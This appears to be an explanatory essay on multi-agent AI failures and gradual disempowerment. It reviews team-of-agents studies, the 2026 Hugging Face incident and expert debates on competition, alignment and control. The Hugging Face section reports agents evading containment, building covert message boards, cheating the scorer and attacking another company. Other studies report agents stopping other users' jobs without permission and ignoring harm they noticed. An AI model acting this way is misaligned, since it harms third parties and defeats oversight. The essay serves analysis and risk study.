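With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, teams caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than single agents did, missing 16 or 17 more of the 28 patients. The gap was about 35 points with two other models and 5 or less with the remaining two. But more capable models did not always have a larger gap. When the task was to build a news recommender that limited misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the others had gaps of 12 to 17.

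Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program or notice that it would harm patients. When they did notice, they more often ignored the problem, made excuses for it or treated it as another agent's job. On average across the models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more sepsis cases than teams. After the researchers adjusted for whether any agent had tested the program, discovered harm and tried to fix it, the gap shrank to 4 points. These behaviours explained much less of the gap in the news task.

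Group chats and peer review did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the whole system's safety, with authority to change any file, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start. This helps explain the failure, because staying within an assigned task is usually good behaviour for an AI agent, but when all eight agents do so, it can leave none of them looking after the system as a whole.

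The study covered only Claude models, and another Claude model judged the agents' behaviour from their transcripts. Its remedy also requires a manager with authority over the whole team. Agents that belong to different people have no such manager, and their owners may want different things.

### Agents with different owners

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied 77 scenarios in which users shared something scarce and made conflicting requests that left room for compromise. The scenarios covered four simulated settings, with up to five models used in each. In every setting, they compared a single agent that served all the users with a team in which each user had a separate agent.

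In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. A single Claude Opus 5 agent serving everyone achieved 64% of the best possible value. A team of Opus 5 agents achieved 30% when they could message one another and 7% when they could not. With the weaker Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 32%, 12% and 2%, in the same order.

Larger teams also had more idle members. As teams grew from 4 to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Agents from OpenAI and the Chinese company Alibaba were more aggressive, stopping or shrinking other users' jobs without permission between four and seven times per run, on average. Runs with such interference usually had higher group scores than runs of the same scenario without it, though the interference could harm the users whose jobs were affected.

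More communication did not reliably solve the problem. In a simulated clinic where agents could read shared patient notes, teams of Opus 5 agents had to find timely appointments for urgent patients and rebook the patients they displaced. They succeeded in 81% of cases without direct messages and about 70% with them. Sometimes agents had the information but didn't use it. Among the cases Opus 5 teams missed when the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, at least one agent had all the facts by the end in 80%.

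Tight coupling seems to have contributed in another setting, where personal assistants shared a food order or a booking. Users' requests nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but it had read them before paying in only 47% to 67% of cases. The researchers then reran failed attempts with some deliberate slack, a rule that blocked payment until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 teams honoured the request in 73% of these reruns, compared with about 46% when the researchers changed nothing.

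Clearer instructions worked even better in the clinic. They raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from about 71% to 95%, above the 84% that a single agent achieved without them. Teams of separate agents therefore need not do worse than a single agent. But the researchers could write good instructions because they controlled the whole setting and had already watched the teams fail. Paliskara and colleagues point out that systems that arise on their own may have no team leader or shared guidance.

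Both experiments show how a group of agents can do badly without any of them being malicious or incompetent. They provide much less evidence about collapse, because each run started afresh and damage could not accumulate. The wasted computing budget also did not weaken other systems, such as hospitals or banks.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to test how well several of its models could hack software. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 then joined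 an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

The agents were trying to cheat on the test, and they seem to have attacked mainly to learn how OpenAI's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many had impossible tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. Most agents already had an answer that would have passed, so the attack gained them nothing. They carried on because they wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had obtained the answer.

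The agents divided the work. One coordinated much of the research into cheating and gave out about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Other agents passed on parts of their assignments. Some risked failing their own tasks to collect information for the group. Some recognised that attacking another company went beyond what OpenAI had asked of them. OpenAI describes one case in which an agent held back because the action looked unauthorised, and another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

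People missed chances to stop this. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using an earlier message board and gaining forbidden internet access. The leaders who responded to a related outage in early July did not know how significant this behavior was. Their repairs erased the message board by chance, but the tests resumed, and by 8 July the agents had built a new one. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not know its agents were hacking the platform. A security alert on 19 July led to the investigation that uncovered the attack.

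Whether this was a distributed failure depends on which actors one counts. No single agent was essential. Agents had set up another message board hours before the main one, and they rebuilt their communications after losing them, much as Critch's walkers keep heading for the restaurant when one of them wanders off. The agents also interfered with one another and sometimes ignored requests to stop, so they were not simply copies of a single mind.

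Their behaviour had a common cause, though. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes that one internal OpenAI model was the main one involved and a second accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. OpenAI found that cheating and unauthorised communication both became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the main model. Hundreds of agents with the same tendencies were stuck on similar tasks and had the same reason to cooperate. O'Connell and colleagues count AI systems with a shared goal as one actor, so they could reasonably count most of these agents as one.

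Responsibility is also fairly easy to assign. Although the incident involved multiple agents, one company trained the models, designed the test and failed to contain it. Critch and Russell's first question, whether one unified group is primarily accountable, therefore has a clear answer.

The activity was much easier to stop because all the agents belonged to OpenAI, which could end it by shutting down its own tests. If the agents had belonged to a dozen companies in several countries, each company could have shut down only its own agents, and the rest would have kept running. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and now accepts that it may sometimes need to slow the development of new capabilities.

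## If every AI did what its owner wanted, would the danger remain?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face did something their developer never wanted. Suppose instead that developers had solved intent alignment, so that every AI system tried to do what its owner wanted. If that would remove the danger, most of the effort should go into alignment research. Otherwise, people would also need ways to restrain competition between firms and between states.

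Christiano and Critch argued about this in the comments on Critch's 2021 post about the production web, the automated companies that come to need no people. Both thought alignment and cooperation would help. Critch wanted more researchers to work on cooperation, because companies already had strong reasons to make their AI do what they wanted. Christiano thought alignment was easier to make progress on.

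### At which step would a firm turn against its owners?

Christiano argued that an aligned firm could automate fully, trade with the other automated firms and produce as efficiently as any of them, while still using the proceeds as its shareholders wished. He asked Critch at which decision such a firm would start using its resources against its shareholders. If food and oxygen were running out, for example, he thought an aligned chief executive should work as hard to secure them as to build factories.

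Critch answered with a story about a company whose automated chief executive meets regularly with the board to check that its decisions match what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to hold fewer of them. The AI warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead. Other companies' boards do the same. Each board wishes the others would stop, but they never reach an agreement.

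Critch's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A company that consults its owners less can act faster, so it gains on its rivals.
2. Owners would prefer every company to slow down, but they fail to agree on it.
3. Each board therefore tells its AI to consult it less, and the AI obeys.
4. Each such step takes the company's decisions slightly further from what people want, and the gaps add up across the economy.
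5. So competition can remove people from control even if each AI serves its owner well enough to stay in use.

Christiano's argument leads the other way:

1. An aligned firm can produce and invest about as efficiently as any other.
2. Competition forces firms to be efficient, but it does not decide who benefits, and an aligned firm leaves that to its owners.
3. Keeping people safe and comfortable would take only a small part of a rich economy's output, so firms that pay for it lose ground very slowly.
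4. So if the owners end up with nothing, some AI must have stopped serving them, which is a failure of alignment.

Christiano argued that such firms would lose ground slowly. He estimated that an owner who saves 95% of their income, in an economy that saves 99% on average, would lose about half their share of the economy by the time it had grown 10,000-fold. If the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the savings rate, the loss is only about a third.

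Christiano and Critch disagree about how much a firm gives up by staying faithful to its owners. Christiano thinks it gives up very little unless alignment itself turns out to be hard. Critch thinks it gives up a lot, because owners have to coordinate with their rivals to avoid a race.

Some of the disagreement is about what "aligned" means. Christiano called an AI that keeps its owners happy day to day while drifting from what they really want "a paradigm example of being misaligned". Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree and was willing to call the firms in the story misaligned. Critch is therefore claiming that competition would stop firms from becoming or staying aligned enough, not that perfectly aligned AI would be dangerous.

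Christiano's argument about owners is stronger, because Critch never identified a decision in which a fully faithful AI would ruin its shareholders. Christiano also asked how automated firms would cooperate more effectively than the people behind them could. Critch suggested that two automated monopolies might agree to charge each other less, but that deal would benefit their shareholders too. Critch's story is more convincing as an explanation of why owners might knowingly accept AI that serves them less well.

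In the same discussion, Critch estimated at least a 10% chance of extinction this century from a race between two or more cultures, and at most about a 3% chance of a takeover by a single AI or group. The estimates in Critch's 2024 post were far higher.

### Is aligning each system enough?

Kulveit and colleagues write that methods for aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions "are not sufficient". They argue that institutions could drift away from people while each AI "successfully follows the local specification of its goals". Christiano could reply that following a specification is different from doing what someone wants.

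*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (Davidson, 2025) argued that the convincing versions of the scenario either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding all the power. Kulveit clarified in the comments that the gradual disempowerment claim assumes AI that does what its developer wants and approves of, and handles conflicts between those wants reasonably well. The claim does not apply to AI that pursues what humanity as a whole would want on reflection. An AI could meet the weaker standard and still help its owner win a race that harms everyone else.

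*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) combines parts of both positions. In its model, once people have no leverage over AI, they stay as well off as they were before AI only if the AI cares about them, which supports Christiano's emphasis on alignment. But if the AI systems that keep more resources for themselves also spread faster, alignment lasts only while someone reliably penalises the misaligned ones. Developers could retire such systems, and customers could stop using them. Critch's boards do the opposite when they let their AI drift in order to keep up.

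### Would good advisers prevent it?

Shulman joined the 2021 discussion on Christiano's side. He argued that AI aligned well enough not to lie about an approaching catastrophe would warn the major powers' governments that unregulated AI or a war could kill everyone, including their leaders. These governments already regulate companies and invade small countries for much weaker reasons, and they have avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons. Only a handful would have to agree. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, added that people could ask aligned AI to work out how AI systems should cooperate.

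Davidson similarly argues that a few dozen people control the leading states and AI companies, and that if they had truthful advisers, it is hard to see why they would compete until they had lost everything. Davidson guesses that scenarios in which all humans lose power even though alignment is solved are about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

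The forecasting researcher Ozzie Gooen complained more broadly that the gradual scenarios are speculative and lack clear steps or a model of the critical factors. Gooen could imagine many worlds in which AI handles complexity and coordination better than people, and in which inequality might grow but humanity as a whole would stay in control. In such a world, an owner who told an AI to obey the law and otherwise do as it liked would first see a forecast of the results. Gooen suggested looking for measurable factors that separate good outcomes from bad ones, such as how wisely the most widely used AI services advise people.

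One reply was that a few people who ignored the forecasts could cause a disaster. Gooen answered that reasonable people would be alarmed by a world that fragile and would make it safer, as they already do with cyberattacks. That seems right for obvious dangers, but it is less reassuring if every step towards the disaster also makes someone richer.

A more serious problem is who the advisers would serve. In the comments on Davidson's post, Kulveit argued that a government's AI would probably serve the government as an institution, not the people who nominally run it. The British tax authority still collects money in the king's name, but the king now has little say in how the state raises or spends it. If the AI instead served one leader personally, the country would be heading toward dictatorship. Another commenter objected that kings lost power through executions and revolutions, not through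 a process too subtle for them to notice. Davidson asked why officials would not foresee the problem and change the AI's goals.

One of Kulveit's co-authors pointed out that leaders often choose bad advisers now and might also do so with AI. Davidson describes how this could happen: customers prefer systems that flatter them, companies avoid selling systems that criticise the industry, and eventually even the companies' own staff have no truthful AI to consult. Davidson found this more convincing than expected but still unlikely, because AI has to be accurate wherever people can check it and employees would want the truth.

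Even honest advice can change who is deciding. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) concludes that a system that can only talk becomes an actor as its user stops second-guessing it. Because the system's answers affect how quickly that happens, it is not enough to check before launch that no single answer can do much harm. This need not be bad if the adviser is aligned. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes how humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. But a user who has stopped checking the advice would find it hard to tell whether the adviser is aligned.

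A well-intentioned AI may also be incompetent. A commenter on Critch's post imagined a military AI that sincerely recommends automatic retaliation, and leaders who trust it because it has done well at other tasks. Shulman replied that an AI good enough to be put in charge of nuclear weapons should also be good at forecasting the risk from automatic retaliation.

### Two firms with obedient AI

A simple case shows when advice is enough. Two firms share a market, and each has AI that does exactly what its owner wants. Each owner can automate quickly, or automate slowly and keep people involved in important decisions. The table gives invented yearly profits in millions of dollars.

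| | Firm B automates slowly | Firm B automates quickly |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A automates slowly** | A earns 100, B earns 100 | A earns 20, B earns 120 |
| **Firm A automates quickly** | A earns 120, B earns 20 | A earns 80, B earns 80 |

Both owners would rather earn 100 than 80. But A earns more by automating quickly whatever B does: 120 instead of 100 if B does not automate quickly, and 80 instead of 20 if B does. The same is true for B, so both automate quickly and earn 80. Each AI obeys its owner perfectly and helps produce this result. If the advisers explained the whole table to both owners, they would still automate quickly, because neither made a mistake.

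Suppose the advisers discover that an owner who automates quickly will also lose some control over the company, a loss the owner values at 30. Automating quickly while the rival waits is then worth only 90, so each owner will wait if the other does. But an owner who waits while the rival automates quickly still gets just 20, compared with 50 if both automate quickly. The advisers' warning will therefore lead both owners to wait only if each also has reliable information about the other's plans. If the loss were valued at 70, automating quickly would be worth 50 if the rival waited and 10 if the rival also automated quickly, so each owner would wait whatever the other did.

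An enforceable agreement changes the numbers in the same way. A fine of 30 would deter each owner from automating quickly if they expected the other to comply, and a fine of 70 would deter them even if they didn't.

Shulman's argument is strongest where the danger is extinction, because the winner of the race would die too, while Critch's is strongest where each step harms the winner only a little. Davidson and the co-authors reached a similar conclusion in their discussion. Davidson accepted that advisers might not warn people enough about a future that was merely much worse than it could have been. One co-author added that rivals who want to cooperate may still disagree about how to divide the gains.

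Repeating the choice every year would also help if each firm could see what the other did. A firm that broke its promise would gain 20 in the first year and then lose 20 a year once the other retaliated, so patient owners would keep their promises. But retaliation would come too late if a one-year lead captured the market permanently.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) gives one reason why two automated firms might earn less than two slower ones. Workers are also customers, so layoffs reduce spending. Each of the two firms keeps everything it saves on wages but bears only half of the lost sales. If every job is equally easy to automate, and the saving per job is between half and all of the sales lost, both firms automate completely and end up poorer, even though they can foresee the result.

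For two ordinary companies, that range is probably narrow. If workers spend 5% of their pay with the two firms, the trap arises only if AI saves between 2.5% and 5% of a wage. With larger savings, both owners profit from full automation. The trap is more plausible for the economy as a whole, where firms together receive most of what workers spend and each firm bears almost none of the loss it causes.

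Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also find that no voluntary agreement would hold, but the firms in their model choose only once and cannot retaliate. A tax on automation would work in the model. The model supports Critch's claim that competition can produce results no owner wants, and it addresses part of Gooen's complaint by spelling out the steps. However, the owners in the model lose profits but keep control of their companies.

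### Does owning capital keep people in power?

According to Davidson, people could stop earning wages and still hold economic power. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human, and AI can invest it for them. If AI systems did earn wages, governments could tax them heavily.

Millidge (2025) disagrees in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, which expands on Kulveit and colleagues' example of the landed aristocracy. Aristocrats owned most of the capital just when industry needed enormous investment, but within 100 to 200 years they were minor players or irrelevant.

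Millidge thinks landowners lost out for several reasons. Factories and railways replaced land as the most valuable capital, and most of the growth went to new firms that outsiders found hard to invest in. Landowners could not judge what a factory was worth to the industrialist who wanted to build it, so they could not charge enough rent to capture the gains. Investors also know less than managers and have little control over them.

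Even small losses add up. If the original owners lose 1% of their share in each round of investment, they have half their original share after 69 rounds, and if they lose 10%, after about seven. Faster growth makes the rounds shorter.

Obedient AI would remove much of this problem. A commenter on Millidge's post observed that managers would no longer work against owners, and owners would have advisers as well informed as anyone else's. It would be like an industrial revolution in which aristocrats with half the capital also had half of all industrialists and workers devoted to making them richer. Other people might still gain at the original owners' expense, as the human industrialists who replaced the aristocrats did, but the machines would not keep anything for themselves. Millidge assumes AI systems that build up capital of their own, and proposes AI that strictly follows human instructions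 as one of the remedies.

Ownership also depends on a state to enforce it. One of Kulveit's co-authors noted in the exchange with Davidson that a worker who loses their savings can still earn a living, while a pensioner who loses their pension may go hungry. If everyone lived on investments, everyone would be in the pensioner's position. The co-author added that, in August 2025, most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Anthropic has since filed to sell shares to the public, but its founders will keep control.

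### What happens to people who own nothing?

Even if obedient AI protected its owners completely, it might not help the many people who own little or no capital. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* discusses an argument from the blog No Set Gauge that existing inequality could become permanent. If AI does all the work, including founding companies, nobody can get rich by working. If everyone also has equally good AI investment advice, all fortunes grow at the same rate. If they grow a hundredfold, $1 million becomes $100 million and $1,000 becomes $100,000, while people with no savings gain nothing.

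Mohseni's model suggests how weak that person's position would be. Suppose AI makes resources five times as productive, so people need only a fifth of them to be as well off as before AI. Suppose also that the AI cares nothing for people and they cannot harm it. A deal that gives them that fifth can then benefit both sides only if the AI would lose more than a fifth of its output without them.

Mohseni notes that if AI is a perfectly aligned tool, the bargain is with the people who control it. Owners whose machines do all the work would lose almost nothing by offering everyone else less. Those without capital would depend on the owners' goodwill or on what they could still win through votes, strikes and protests. A peaceful agreement could leave them worse off than before AI, because bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if the talks failed.

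This is the concentration of power that Davidson expects, and it could happen even if every AI obeyed its owner. Davidson suggests that governments could tax AI, give everyone a share of the money, and require them to invest it and live on the returns. People would then have an income that didn't depend on a new government decision every year. But to start such a scheme, people without capital would need enough political power to make the owners pay for it.

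## Would people notice and resist in time?

Almost every way of stopping a slow loss of control takes political power, including making the owners of AI share their gains. In most of the scenarios so far, people notice the problem too late or cannot agree on what to do. Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences thinks real societies would resist more than this. Two computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, expect AI to spread slowly enough for institutions to adapt. The main reason to doubt both views is that people can see a problem clearly and still have little reason to act on it.

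### A society that fights back

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička argues that the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback loops that make the danger worse, leave out most conflict and organised opposition, and extend present trends as if people's attitudes would barely change. A feedback loop could also reduce the danger if people who lost their jobs to machines organised and a worried government then limited automation.

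The complaint about feedback is somewhat overstated. Kulveit and colleagues discuss votes, strikes and boycotts, and give reasons why AI would weaken them. Kasirzadeh's story includes people who resist surveillance, although governments respond by increasing it. A fairer complaint is that neither scenario explores what would happen if the opposition won.

Jedlička lists several social processes that could reverse a trend or split it into different paths. One is interpretation, in which people respond to what they believe about AI, accurate or not, just as a healthy bank can fail because its customers think it is failing. Jedlička notes that the real cause of a layoff may matter less than what the public blames for it. Layoffs that companies attribute to AI could therefore have political effects even if AI caused only some of them.

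Beliefs can then lead to organised action. English textile workers destroyed machinery in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. Recent opponents of AI have gone on hunger strike and tried to sabotage training data, and Hollywood's writers have bargained for limits on AI use. Many of the workers at risk from AI are highly skilled, which may help them organise. But Jedlička also expects a rival bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose jobs and investments depend on AI. The machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, so these precedents are better evidence that people will resist than that they will succeed.

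Institutions can also send countries down different paths. Early choices are often hard to undo, such as the railway gauge Britain fixed by law in 1846. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and China's Communist Party has tighter control over companies. Jedlička therefore doubts that AI would disempower people everywhere in the same way. This is a good objection to any scenario in which all countries follow the same path, but it is weaker if countries that restrict AI fall behind and have to copy the others.

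The last process is psychological. Jedlička describes a study in which children bonded within days with robots that could not speak, and used them as a source of security while separated from their mothers. People who grow up with such machines might defend them. Others might rebel, because people often try to regain freedom they feel they are losing.

### When expectation comes first

A *technological singularity* is a hypothetical point at which AI advances so abruptly, perhaps by improving itself, that it transforms society. Jedlička's *social singularity* is a sudden social break that people bring about because they expect a technological one. It could happen years before the technology arrived, or even if it never did. If enough people believed that AI was about to take over, they might force governments to stop its development, which would prevent the takeover they expected.

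Some of this anticipation was visible in September 2026. Safety concerns took over public debate that month, according to *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* (Sinha, 2026), after the attack on Hugging Face and the public resignation of an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Similar waves of concern have come at least once a year, by Sinha's count, since an open letter called for a pause in 2023, but none of the earlier ones stopped frontier development.

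Expecting powerful AI can also lead governments to build it faster. In the same month, President Trump told the United Nations that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins. A government that believes this has a reason to race, even though the same expectation could also drive a movement to stop AI.

Jedlička accepts that the paper does not specify when any of these processes would prevail. The paper also allows that AI could gradually displace people for years before a revolt interrupts the process, and that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order. The critique is therefore a good reason to consider more possible futures, but not to regard disempowerment as unlikely. Social conflict could even be the shock that triggers the collapse in Kasirzadeh's accumulative pathway.

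### Does slow adoption give people time?

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, because they consider it comparable to electricity or the internet, which took decades to transform society. They distinguish *invention*, the development of new AI methods, from *innovation*, which turns those methods into products. People and firms then have to adopt the products, and whole industries have to reorganise around them. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that rapid invention does little to shorten these later stages.

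People who expect AI to spread slowly cite electricity as their main precedent. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, electric motors brought few measurable gains in productivity. Factory owners first had to redesign their buildings around production lines, give workers more autonomy, and change how they hired and trained people. Much of the knowledge AI would need is unwritten, as it was with electricity, so each organisation may have to learn for itself.

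Safety concerns slow adoption further where mistakes can cause serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether they are likely to commit a crime. Most used decades-old statistical methods. A more complex tool for predicting sepsis missed two thirds of cases when hospitals used it. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which made it look accurate in testing but didn't help catch cases early.

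They also warn against counting AI users without measuring how much they use it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

The 2026 figures support part of this argument. If AI adoption among UK firms with ten or more employees kept rising by its recent nine or so percentage points a year, it would reach 90% in around six years, much sooner than the pace of electricity's adoption might suggest. But only about 3.5% of these firms use AI extensively. Anthropic, where Claude writes most of the code, is an exception.

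Narayanan and Kapoor have kept to their position. In a June 2026 essay that Willison quotes, they argue that evidence from software engineering is enough to reject the idea that AI will cause mass layoffs once it reaches some level of capability. Few regulations protect programmers' jobs, so they expect most other professions to be safer still. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July talk at a machine learning conference, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example from AI that improves itself. Anthropic's growing reliance on Claude for its own research makes that exception harder to dismiss. Narayanan takes the possibility seriously, but argues that no laboratory breakthrough would suddenly put everyone out of work.

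Slow adoption is a stronger argument against a sudden takeover than against gradual disempowerment. It gives people time to correct mistakes, but they still have to use that time. Electrification took decades, and by the end no country could realistically have gone back. Kulveit and colleagues' argument requires only that AI keep replacing people until they no longer have the power to reverse the change.

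A better answer to Kulveit and colleagues is that AI will never replace people completely. In an interview quoted by Kling (2026), in *AI Links, 7/18/2026*, Narayanan predicts that AI will do any task that someone can specify precisely. People will keep the rest, including deciding what to do next, because leaving it to AI would expose them to "unknown unknowns". If so, companies and governments would still need people, who would keep some implicit control. But this assumes that organisations stay cautious even when caution is expensive, which the company boards in Critch's story fail to do. Such work could also employ only a few thousand executives, while everyone else lost their leverage.

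Institutions do sometimes adapt quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the new limits on trading that followed the 2010 flash crash. Regulators in that case were responding to a sudden, visible fall in prices and had a clear idea of what they wanted to prevent. A slow transfer of decisions to machines might never cause such an event, which is a problem if governments act only after a crisis.

### Why people might notice and still not act

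AI's benefits are often real and immediate. A patient who gets a faster diagnosis or a business that cuts its costs has a good reason to want more AI, and a politician who proposed to take it away would have to explain what people would get in return. People's loss of collective influence would come later, and no single purchase would noticeably add to it.

The economist Mancur Olson explained why small groups with large stakes often defeat large groups with small ones. Suppose a policy on automation costs each of 100 million people $30 a year and earns ten companies $200 million each. The public loses $3 billion, which is more than the $2 billion the companies gain. But each company can justify spending millions on lobbying, while few people would give up an afternoon to save $30.

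Firms and countries that hold back also face a collective action problem, since they bear the burden of restraint while others get most of the benefit.

Politicians get more credit for responding to a visible emergency than for preventing one. Sahoo (2026) argues in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* that AI would make this worse by promoting whatever attracts the most attention. Institutions would then move staff and money from prevention to crisis response, and delegate more decisions to AI because human deliberation would seem slow. Eventually they would lose the expertise to challenge those decisions, and AI systems would keep acting on outdated human values.

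This is a theoretical argument with a simulation, and Sahoo ran no experiment on people or institutions. The main equation is

$$C_{t+1} = C_t\,(1 - \delta D_t - \alpha U_t)$$

where $C_t$ is people's capacity to challenge and change AI decisions in year $t$, and $D_t$ is the share of decisions they delegate. $U_t$ is 1 if they leave their capacity unused and 0 if they use it. Sahoo sets the yearly loss from delegation, $\delta$, at 8% and the loss from disuse, $\alpha$, at 9%, drawing on research into outsourcing, privatisation and fading skills. An institution that delegated everything and never used its own judgement would lose 17% of its remaining capacity each year, and have about 6% left after 15 years.

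In the simulations, the loss becomes irreversible after 15 to 20 years, or anywhere from 8 to 50 years with other plausible rates. Formal procedures for challenging AI decisions delay this by several years but do not prevent it. Sahoo treats the unchanged endpoint as a sign that the result is robust. However, no choice of rates could have produced a recovery, because the term in brackets in the equation can never exceed 1, so capacity can only fall or stay level.

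The result changes if we add one check, with training and recruitment restoring five percentage points of the original capacity every year. Even with total delegation and disuse, capacity then settles at about 29% (0.05 ÷ 0.17) instead of falling towards zero. The calculation doesn't show whether 29% would be enough, but leaving out such a check is the kind of omission Jedlička complains about.

Sahoo also offers a case study of the US federal budget, in which inflation-adjusted spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024 and did not recover when the economy did. This fits the idea that crises crowd out prevention, but AI played no part in most of the decline, and one country's budget cannot rule out other explanations. Some of the figures are also doubtful. Sahoo puts prevention at about 86% of all federal spending in 2007, when $150 billion was only about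 5% of it.

### What did people resist in 2026?

Some Americans resisted AI in 2026. Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* reports that the country's two largest school districts announced bans on students' use of generative AI in September. New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles's is a moratorium for all students.

AI was also an issue in November's midterm elections. *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale, describes candidates of both parties campaigning on job losses, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that they blamed on data centres. Transformer's analysis, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, found that campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly and those favouring safety did well, though AI seemed to decide votes only in some local races and ballot measures. It judged that strong federal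 legislation had become much more likely but would still need President Trump's signature.

These campaigns only partly address the processes in the scenarios. Job losses are the closest match, because the need for human labour is one of the main sources of people's influence. School bans may help too, if they keep children practising skills they would otherwise leave to machines. None of these campaigns was about companies handing their management to AI, or governments using it for administration and security. People have less reason to object to those changes, which can happen out of sight and may make services better.

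Opposition to data centres could slow every scenario, since all of them depend on computing power. But the usual objections are about water and electricity, and a developer can sometimes meet those objections and build anyway. In August 2025, Tucson's city council unanimously rejected a large data centre after residents protested about its demand for both. The developer then pursued the project outside the city, with a design that used much less water. In the interview *Andy Masley on Why Data Centers Aren't the Real AI Problem* (Mounk, 2026), Masley argues that fears about AI's water use are overblown. If voters came to agree, some of the opposition might disappear even though AI was still displacing people.

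This resembles Christiano's prediction that people would sense a problem and push for reform in the wrong places. But the evidence is early, and movements can change their aims. A coalition that formed over electricity bills could later demand limits on automated government. The elections also show that voters and campaigners can still pressure the AI industry, one of the checks Kulveit and colleagues expect to weaken.

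### What do experts expect?

Experts disagreed about the most likely route to catastrophe even before most of the gradual scenarios existed. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) reports an August 2020 survey sent to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, 75 of whom replied. Respondents assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and divided the probability among takeover by a single AI, each of the two parts of Christiano's *What failure looks like*, war, misuse, and "other".

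The median answer for each named scenario was between 10% and 12.5%, and for "other" it was 20%. These are shares of the total risk, so someone who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% and assigned a tenth of that risk to Part I would give Part I a 1% chance. Although the medians were similar, individual answers varied widely, and for every scenario at least one researcher gave a probability of 70% or more. The median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 (random guessing) to 6 (complete certainty).

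The more recent *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about harm over five years, in three rounds between September and November 2025. After each of the first two rounds, the experts saw one another's anonymous answers and reasons and could revise their own. They rated the risks they knew about from a list of 24, dividing 100 points among five levels of harm for each risk. Examples of the worst level, "catastrophic", included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, and civilisation-scale damage to democracy.

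They did this twice, first assuming that organisations and governments added no new safeguards, then assuming that they made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". The table gives the average probability of catastrophic harm by late 2030 for four of the highest-rated risks.

| Risk | No new safeguards | Pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous AI capabilities** | 21.5% | 12% |
| **Weapons and cyberattacks** | 21.0% | 12% |
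| **Concentration of power** | 18.0% | 11% |
| **Competitive races** | 16.6% | 7% |

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm without new safeguards. With safeguards, they still gave five risks more than a 10% chance, and none less than 5%. They seem to have thought that ordinary policy could do more about races than about concentrated power. But the study did not specify the safeguards, so different experts may have imagined different policies.

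A catastrophe in this sense can also be far smaller than an existential one. Hurricane Katrina, which did about $125 billion of damage, would have qualified on cost alone. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists who volunteer for such a study may be unusually worried, and that experts in a subject often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do.

The experts' ratings may instead understate the risk from gradual scenarios. Five years is a short time for people to lose control of an economy, and Saeri and colleagues note that experts may find a security disaster easier to picture on the study's scale than a slow social change. Overreliance on AI, probably the closest category to Kulveit and colleagues' concern, ranked only 20th for severity but came eighth when the whole panel chose the three risks that worried them most.

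The experts also rated AI users and the general public as the most vulnerable to AI's risks, but gave most of the responsibility for reducing those risks to governments, regulators, standards bodies and the developers of general-purpose AI. The companies that use AI may not be paying much attention to the risks. *Unmitigated?* (2026) compared the risks that the world's largest companies acknowledge with the experts' severity ratings, and found a lack of acknowledgement.

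## How could rival companies and states agree to slow down?

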